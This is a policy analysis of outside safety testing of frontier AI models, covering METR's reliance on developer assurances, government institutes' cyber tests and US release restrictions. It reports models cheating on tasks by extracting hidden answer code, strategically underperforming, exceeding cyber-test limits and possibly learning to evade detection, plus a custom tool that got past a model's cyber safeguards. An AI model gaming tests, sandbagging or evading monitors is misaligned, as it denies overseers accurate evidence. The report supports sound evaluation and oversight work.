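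Supplementation is different because the outsider may be running the only test. A company with no specialists in a classified field has good reason to hire outside ones, and it may be safer as a result. But a company that brings in extra people at a busy time might test more than it could have alone, or it might move its own staff to other work, as the safety team did in the hypothetical memory example. The forum's statement that outsiders do not replace internal processes can be true of the company's testing as a whole even when an outsider replaces the internal test for one risk.

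Helping outsiders to test well can also make their tests more alike. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its software that lets a model carry out programming tasks. Without such help, an evaluator might badly underestimate what a model can do. But if all the evaluators stopped at that baseline, any weakness in Codex would affect all their results. The UK AISI went further and used Codex to build a custom attack tool, which got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

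### Who did the tests in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card, compared with nearly five internal ones.

Different developers often use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it is significantly more concentrated than would be expected if it were spread by chance.

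An evaluator that works with several companies can compare their models and learn from each job. But if its methods have a blind spot, it will miss the same fault at every company. Shared funding creates a similar weakness, since a change in one funder's priorities could affect the testing of several developers' models at once.

The 68 percent figure counts evaluations without weighting them by effort, so a quick multiple-choice test counts as much as weeks of work by experts trying to break a model's safeguards. The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss outside tests that a company never mentioned and internal tests that it chose not to publish.

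Outside evaluators do not run most of the testing that developers publish. A reader who sees several well-known evaluators named in a system card could easily overestimate how much of the testing they did.

### How often companies publicly act on a finding

The most systematic evidence on what happens after outside testing comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public signs that companies or policymakers had responded.

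The researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. From these, they selected the 211 adverse findings that were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

| Findings | Number |
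|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those 211, taken up in policy | 40 |
| Of those 40, involving binding action | 1 |
| Of the 211, meeting the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of those 179, with a specific and proportionate public response by the company | 25 |
| Of those 179, without one | 154 |

The researchers found no adequate public response from the company for 86 percent of the significant-risk findings. They counted a response only if the company had taken a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They did not count general promises to improve, or repairs that the company made without saying what had prompted them.

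This last rule is the study's main weakness as a measure of what companies do. A company may repair a fault quietly because describing the repair would help attackers, or it may include the repair in a large update. It may also have already found the fault in its own testing, in which case two independent checks would have worked as intended, but the study would still record no response.

The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14 percent, but it is hard to say by how much. If companies quietly fixed a quarter of the 154 findings that appear to have had no response, they acted on about 35 percent of all 179. If they quietly fixed half, they acted on 57 percent. To have acted on 80 percent, they would have had to quietly fix more than three-quarters.

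The selection of reports could bias the result either way. An evaluator may leave out a fault that the developer fixed before publication, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. If a developer uses its contract to block an adverse finding, that finding never enters the study, and the company looks better than it should. Publicly announcing a repair also does not prove that it worked.

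The sample is also much broader than the tests that developers commission before a launch. It includes academic work, and academics often test models already on the market. The 86 percent therefore does not measure how often a company ignores an evaluator it has hired, which is the figure that would matter most for a release decision.

There were few binding actions partly because the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in the last month that the study covers, and few other authorities could have ordered a change to a model before then. Repeating the study in two years would give better evidence of whether regulators use outside findings.

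Despite these limits, the study matters to anyone who relies on outside testing. A regulator who sees that an evaluator has reported a dangerous fault might assume that the developer has dealt with it. In most of these cases, the regulator could not have confirmed that from public documents and would have had to ask. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for responding to findings, verifying repairs and following up could make companies respond more consistently.

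### Changes that followed outside findings

Some outside findings lead to changes. The Belfer study includes 25 documented responses, and OpenAI describes in some detail a case involving gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it to become dangerous in biology or hacking. The company tried this itself, in a large experiment that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat. It then gave outside reviewers its methods and test records. Over several weeks, the reviewers pointed out gaps that could have affected the release decision, and OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response. It also published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

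The reviewers did less testing because OpenAI had already done it, but they first examined OpenAI's methods. That is close to justified reliance, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the tests.

In this case, OpenAI changed its test of the model. A better test can prevent a bad release, but it would not meet the Belfer study's definition of a response, which requires a measure such as a new safeguard. Outside testing can therefore be useful in ways the study does not count.

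The attack that the UK AISI found on GPT-5.5 is harder to classify. OpenAI discusses it as a lesson in how to test safeguards against expert attackers and does not mention a repair. The company may have made one, but readers of its account cannot tell whether the same attack still worked.

Outside testers can also reveal problems in the testing arrangements. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cyber tests. It blamed both the models' growing abilities and the way the tests had been set up and controlled. The tester runs such a test, but the developer supplies the model, sometimes with lowered safeguards, so each could expect the other to keep the model contained. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI said it would give testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work. That should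 clarify what the tester has to do, provided that somebody also checks that the controls are in place.

### Whether developers test less themselves

Neither the mapping of system cards nor the Belfer study compared how much developers test internally when outsiders also test and when they don't. Internal evaluations make up 68 percent of those published, which is consistent with no reduction in internal testing, or with a large one if the share would otherwise have been 80 percent.

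Some of what developers have published suggests that outside testing does not lead them to reduce their own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it will develop its internal attacks on its own safeguards until they find potential weaknesses better than the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find faults. The outsiders' work thus gives the internal team a standard to beat. However, this is a plan, and a company that is proud of its safety work has reason to announce such plans.

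Developers sometimes skip or weaken internal tests, but their published reasons don't involve outside evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company did not rerun its safety tests on a more computationally intensive setting of the model, because it considered the results from the standard setting a good proxy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, but it did not blame this on having hired an evaluator.

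Any reduction would be most likely where outsiders provide staff or expertise and where several already work on the same risk. One company's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testers. At least four worked on biological risks, including SecureBio, FAR.AI and the American and British government institutes. A safety manager short of staff could reasonably think biology was well covered. Whether it was well covered would depend on how much the outsiders' tests differed and what each left out.

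The issue will matter more as outside testing grows. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with evaluators, amid doubts about the science and about the field's independence. As this work expands, researchers could repeat the mapping every year and sort the tests by risk to see whether internal tests disappear from the areas that outsiders enter. They would still need the company's records to find out why.

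## What outside evaluators test and what they take on the developer's word

Evaluators also rely on developers. An outside tester rarely sees how a company trained a model or what the company's staff do with it, so the tester has to ask the company and often cannot check the answers. METR prints some of these answers in its reports, so readers can see which parts of a conclusion come from METR's own tests and which come from the company.

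### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model that writes software over long sessions. METR examined whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could cause either of two dangers. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise causes AI development to accelerate rapidly. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the resources it needs to run without human help and evades attempts to shut it down. METR chose these two because it considers an AI takeover unlikely until a system is capable of at least one of them.

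METR first measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model attempted 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which METR had estimates of human completion times. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5.

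METR then estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected the trend to April 2026. It allowed for OpenAI having had such a model in-house for 60 days before release, and took a figure near the top of the resulting range, 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a figure under 20 hours.

Finally, METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger. AI systems tended to do worse on real work than on tests, and some that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR concluded that the risk was low unless something broke the trend, such as a breakthrough in algorithms.

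METR also said that it had not assessed the model's alignment, its usefulness for biological or other weapons, other kinds of misuse, its persuasiveness or the effects of widespread use. Nor did it assess sabotage by the model inside the company that built it, which it had examined for GPT-5. METR said it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration with the developer.

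Other testers covered some of the risks that METR left out. OpenAI tested the model's knowledge of biology, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. Others may therefore examine a risk that METR omits, but METR's finding of low risk does not cover it.

### The statements METR assumed were true

A time horizon could be misleadingly short if the model had deliberately done badly, or if OpenAI knew a much better way of running it. METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities. It also ran the model in OpenAI's Codex software, which seemed to work worse than METR's own set-up.

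But reading a model's reasoning is of little use if the developer has trained the model to keep certain thoughts out of it. METR could not inspect the training, so it sent OpenAI a list of questions. The table below paraphrases the assumptions METR needed and the answers it received.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
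| The model was not far better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering with tests | Its abilities fitted the trend expected from the added computing power, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
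| The model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed for its assessment that they were true. They are therefore developer assurances, meaning statements by the developer that an evaluator relies on without verifying.

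METR no longer assessed sabotage as a danger in its own right, but it still needed to know that the model could not easily tamper with the evidence. The table's row on sabotage covers this point, on which METR took OpenAI's word. The corresponding table for GPT-5 had no such row.

METR based its conclusion on more than these answers. It thought the model too unreliable to carry out an elaborate deception without leaving traces, and the time horizon agreed with its impressions of the model and with other benchmark scores, though some of those scores also came from OpenAI.

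An assurance can be false without anyone lying. If each of the eight statements in the first four rows independently had a 2 percent chance of being wrong, there would be about a 15 percent chance that at least one was wrong. Many such errors would not change the conclusion, but failing to disclose a way to double the model's performance might.

The evaluation included a mix-up of this kind. On 11 November OpenAI told METR which version of the model was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so, and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. OpenAI's staff evidently did not know everything about the model they had supplied, and METR had two days between the warning and the draft to find anything else OpenAI had missed.

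Even so, METR is better off with unverified answers than with none. It first used the checklist for GPT-5, and according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Written answers also commit the company to specific claims. If an employee or a regulator later finds that OpenAI did train the model to hide its reasoning, they can point to the false statement.

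OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR's informal understanding was that they would look only for confidential information, and it said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

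### How the developer cites the evaluation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) presents METR's finding and the reasons for it, one of which is that "developer assurances and robustness checks support this picture". OpenAI adds that it confirmed that METR's results were in line with expectations and that METR "is not missing key information". METR thus relied partly on OpenAI's statements to reach a conclusion that OpenAI then cited and vouched for.

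OpenAI named the assurances and directed readers to METR's full report, but its summary leaves out that METR had not verified the assurances and that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text. OpenAI had printed a table of the assurances in the GPT-5 system card, so readers could at least see what they were.

The system card gives no sign that OpenAI decided the model was safe because METR said so, which would make the circular reliance more worrying. OpenAI ran five of its own evaluations of whether the model could help to improve AI, and reported that the results fell short of its "High" threshold. It did not mention cutting any of them because METR was testing too. The documents therefore show METR relying on OpenAI, but not mutual deference.

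The more likely mistake is for a reader to treat OpenAI's statements and METR's conclusion as independent evidence, which counts some of OpenAI's statements twice. METR itself mainly contributed the time horizon, the search of the transcripts, and the judgement that 20 hours would not be enough.

A result in the same system card bears on one of METR's assumptions. Apollo found that the model was about as deceptive as GPT-5 overall but more likely to underperform strategically in some tasks. METR had found no sign of this. The two results may be compatible, since the evaluators used different tasks, but OpenAI reported them in separate sections without comparing them. Working out whether Apollo's finding weakened METR's would have required access to both sets of results.

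Anthropic has also cited outside testing in support of a broader judgement than the tester made. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". But METR (2026) explained in its summary of its work on the model that it had looked for evidence on whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at the company, and had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's wording is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily mistake findings consistent with its conclusion for confirmation of it.

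### What changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. By the third evaluation, OpenAI was giving METR more to work with, but METR learned less from its own measurements.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | Faster AI research, sabotage and deception of evaluators, rogue replication | Faster AI research, rogue replication | Fully automated AI research |
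| Time horizon | About 2¼ hours | About 2¾ hours | No reliable figure |
| Access to the model's reasoning | In some tests | In some tests | Yes, unedited |
| Information from OpenAI | Answers to a checklist | Answers to a checklist, benchmark scores | Answers to a questionnaire, benchmark scores, reports of internal incidents |

The GPT-5 evaluation lasted three weeks, a week longer than the next one, but METR thought it still came too late. Thieves could steal a model, and its developer's staff could use it, before its public release, so if GPT-5 had been dangerous, the best time to act would have passed before METR received access.

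OpenAI gave METR two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a guide to running the model in Codex, and told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. The model made testing difficult because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The same choice had made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon would have risen only from about 2¾ to 3¾ hours if cheating had counted as success.

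METR decided that none of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's information had supported a measurement by METR in November 2025, but this time it helped replace one.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that METR's judgement took account of results and incident reports from OpenAI. METR judged that the model did not reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for AI self-improvement. OpenAI went further and concluded that the model was below "High", a lower level, but METR's report does not confirm this.

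METR found the incident reports reassuring because they suggested that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour and was willing to disclose it. But it warned that it might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It could not rule this out with a traditional pre-release test, which does not include deep access to a company's internal systems.

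The same shift has happened with Anthropic's models. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it turned to the trend and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, three months later, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR used its own tests to complement this.

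Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who have only the developer's account can find weak reasoning or missing arguments, but they cannot tell that a factual claim is false unless it conflicts with something else they know.

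Models had outgrown METR's tasks, and developers had information that METR could not produce for itself. An evaluator in that position can come to rely more on a developer while working as hard as before. None of this suggests that METR put in less effort because developers were also testing.

### Why evaluators ask narrow questions

Some testers say they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers may have to share one capped connection to the model, so they cannot finish large tests before the release. Good tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that building a harder version of one hacking benchmark responsibly would mean buying undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

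Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators face short deadlines and limited access because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies choose to let evaluators in, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

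METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of four developers, that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and that this affects its work. It let each developer withdraw silently at any point before that developer approved the use of its information, and it objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. A careful author might drop such claims anyway, but readers cannot tell how many of these decisions METR would have made if its access had been secure.

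Confidentiality terms can also affect which questions are worth asking. METR's agreement with OpenAI let METR freely publish anything that depended only on public information or access, but OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on its secrets. Under such terms, an evaluator can be sure of publishing a model's score once the model is on sale, but the company might block a judgement about how well it monitors its own use of the model, even though that judgement may matter more.

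Few people have the skills to ask broader questions. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. Krywko also notes that the field has no standard for a rigorous audit.

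Evaluators also have good reasons to ask narrow questions. A claim that a model is safe covers so many situations that no set of tests could settle it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make the kind of structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may have learned only to do well on that benchmark.

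METR's forecast for OpenAI's models, by contrast, could be tested, because a time horizon far above 13 hours in early 2026 would have refuted it. METR's later estimate for GPT-5.4 was not far above that, even before METR discounted the model's shortcuts. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, made two months after the forecast's date, was 11 hours, but its confidence interval extends to 40 hours. These results fit the forecast but don't strongly confirm it. They also don't test METR's other main judgement, that a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

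A narrow evaluation creates a gap in coverage only if someone relies on it for more than it covers. METR's list of exclusions helps to prevent this by making clear that METR did not check whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could help to make a weapon. A regulator who has read only that METR found the risk low might well assume that METR had checked.

### The charge that evaluations shift the burden of proof

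Some critics think outside evaluation as a whole does harm. The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, subtitled *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, argues that evaluators should get no further funding and perhaps stop work. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence, and recommends that donors support ControlAI instead.

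In 2023, leading AI experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. With so much at stake and so little agreement, the author thinks a company should have to prove that its research will not kill everyone before it continues. In the author's view, evaluators reverse this burden of proof by accepting that companies may go ahead until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and government bodies then have to prove the danger at their own expense.

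The author also argues that evaluators make companies falsely appear to have independent approval. Companies decide when and on what terms evaluators get access, and people in the field have told the author that they would lose that access if they criticised a company publicly. Many senior evaluators used to work at the companies they now test, including METR's chief executive, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The author says that when these evaluators do not raise an alarm, others take their silence as neutral confirmation that the situation is not urgent.

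METR's reports support part of the charge about the burden of proof. METR tries to show that the risk is low rather than waiting for proof of danger, but if it cannot show this, the developer does not have to act. METR could not reliably measure the ability it most wanted to test in GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposed rule would have counted that uncertainty against release until OpenAI resolved it. Instead, METR looked for other evidence, and OpenAI made the decision itself without needing METR's agreement. OpenAI's own tests may have justified that decision.

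Readers who replied to the essay disputed its claim that the laws evaluators' plans depend on do not exist. They named the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and laws in Texas and South Korea, and pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluation of the most serious risks. Their objection is stronger now that the AI Office has its enforcement powers. The essay's claim that evaluations have rarely constrained anyone is better supported, since the Belfer researchers found almost no binding action.

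One commenter wrote that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting these laws passed and implemented. Others argued that legislators can require testing more easily when organisations already know how to do it. The first commenter added that before a law exists, the public has to make the case for one. American drug makers did not have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public outcry over a disaster. On this view, voluntary evaluations are an early stage in moving the burden onto companies. The author replies that voluntary evaluations draw money and attention away from campaigning for such laws. Neither side offers evidence of what campaigners or legislators would have done without evaluators.

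On independence, the commenter replied that expertise is rare and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because that is where people learn how it works. The commenter added that critics should judge evaluators by what they do. Another reader thought this too generous, since people who share friends and a professional culture may also share assumptions, even if they are all honest. Evaluation firms from outside that circle would help, but their staff would need time to gain the same knowledge.

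Evaluators sometimes contradict the companies that give them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data, under an agreement that let Anthropic remove non-public information but let METR disclose that information had been removed.

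## Government institutes that test models but do not decide on release

A state can give its testers things METR lacks, such as secret knowledge of how attackers work and a legal right to see whatever they ask for. Britain's institute has the secret knowledge, but it depends on companies for access and cannot forbid a release. The American institute is in much the same position. In June 2026, however, another office in its department forced two models off the market, so US developers can no longer treat government testing as only advisory.

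### How the UK institute describes its job

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Three months after the launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it was "not a regulator" but provided "a secondary check", and that it was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose models it tested. Its tests were not comprehensive, and it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It also did not guarantee that its feedback to companies was accurate.

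That November its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that companies were "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". They also reported that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, which they considered critical to its power and independence. Two years later, in 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* still described it as a research organisation within a government department. The institute's *Incident Report*, from the same year, gives its role as understanding what frontier models can do and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". Neither description mentions a power to demand a model or stop a launch.

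Readers can't tell from these disclaimers how thoroughly the institute tested a particular model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two trying to draw out the model's abilities. The most serious cases get several weeks of testing, which can include attacks by experts. The institute did not yet know how far it could trust a reassuring result from the quick tests.

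The institute's silence is also hard to interpret. In 2024 it said it could not test every released model. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it withholds some results because they are sensitive. These are good reasons, but an outsider who sees no warning about a model cannot tell whether the institute found nothing, found something it could not publish, or never tested the model.

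The institute also chooses what to examine partly to avoid repeating others' work. Relying on that work is justified only if the institute has checked its quality.

### A government test that agreed with the developer

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity when it released the model on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Under its framework, OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, without human help, either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

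The UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on its hardest simulated company network, which had taken five months to build. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, failed every time. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical.

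This is stronger confirmation than a review of OpenAI's own evidence would have been, because the institute designed the test and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The test also distinguished the two models rated Critical from the one rated lower. But it involved only one simulated network, with no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. It is therefore better evidence on the second route to a Critical rating than on the first, which requires success against many real systems.

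The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). That is the right way to measure what a model could do in the worst case. But once a developer has rated a model Critical, the decision to release it depends largely on whether its safeguards are good enough, which this test did not measure. The institute does test safeguards at other times, and it defeated those on GPT-5.5. The British government agreed with OpenAI that GPT-6.2 Astra was dangerous, but someone who heard only that it had tested the model before launch and agreed with OpenAI might conclude that it had cleared the model.

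The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and the institute published its results on 1 December. OpenAI could have seen the findings before the launch, but its customers could not have read them until the institute published them. The institute had also published a less welcome finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The institute is evidently willing to publish results that embarrass a developer, but results published after a launch can influence how people use the model but not whether the company launches it.

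### How voluntary testing in the US acquired a threat

The US institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let it test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later did the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A commentary in Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have authorised such a requirement without a basis in statute. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, also published in Just Security, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) welcomed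 the framework but complained that it was not compulsory.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government compelled a company by other means. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited a possible way around their cyber safeguards. As Lawfare explained, Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The US had previously applied such controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model.

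Mythos came back first, for more than 100 American institutions, as thezvi noted at the time in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. The block ended on 1 July. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch".

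Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank and distrusts the administration, but some commentators on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the testing programme as an involuntary licensing or preapproval regime. Conner makes the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Although no single step amounts to licensing, the government now asks to see models early, has shown that it will take one off the market, and has had another company wait for permission. A developer that has seen this will find it hard to refuse a request.

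This power may not be legally secure. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the model usually stays on American servers while people abroad use it. If a court accepted this argument, the government would need another way to stop a release. A real licensing system would also require every developer to apply and would judge them all by the same rules. The evidence here comes from two companies over about a month.

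Conner's description of the government's power that summer still seems right, whatever that power is called. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could have shut out the UK institute, but the institute was evidently still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra a month later.

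Because the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell why the government allows a model's release. A buyer cannot assume that permission to release GPT-5.6 means officials found its safeguards adequate, since officials can have other reasons for restricting or allowing a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. By that reasoning, a model could return to the market unchanged because its likely targets had become safer. Another checker cannot establish what the government examined, and so could not justify relying on its permission.

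The episode also weakens the claim that government testers never decide on release, at least in the US. CAISI did not issue the order against Anthropic, but it belongs to the same department as the bureau that did. It is unclear whether CAISI's tests played any part. A company that gives CAISI a model must now consider whether an unwelcome result could lead to a ban. Nothing comparable has happened in Britain, so the UK institute's statement about itself still holds.

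Even after June, the White House did not present itself as the body responsible for stopping dangerous models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official as saying in September that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". Rozenshtein reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. One would expect such statements in a case of mutual deference, since the official looked to the companies to act and Amodei wanted the government to be able to. But neither said that their own side was checking less as a result.

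### Whether people take a test for approval

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a UK government press release, is the nearest British example of officials presenting testing as assurance. It describes how the institute helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities, then includes the phrase "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable". Despite the institute's disclaimers, a casual reader could take that as a promise that the models are safe. However, the release covers general trends in AI and contains no assurance about any particular model.

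As a user of AI, the government has treated the institute's results more carefully. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a joint text by DSIT, the institute's parent department, and NCSC, the cyber security centre, cites the institute's tests as evidence that models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. It also cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. Officials used the institute's tests as a reason to do more tests of their own, and the text describes work on using frontier AI safely in the government's own cyber defence.

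Developers also name the institute in their documents. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list the institute's work on the model's alignment, and on how well people can monitor the model, as external evaluations. The alignment work is listed beside Apollo Research's. This gives a state body the same status as a private evaluator, which is accurate, though some readers will give more weight to the government's name.

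No minister, buyer or developer in these cases cites a British test as approval of a model. The cases are too few to show that nobody does so, and a customer who skips a check because "the government has looked at it" may never write that down. The clearest case of people treating government involvement as approval is GPT-5.6, for which the government had in fact given permission. They would be mistaken only if they also assumed that the government had found the model safe.

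### Whether testers should be able to block a release

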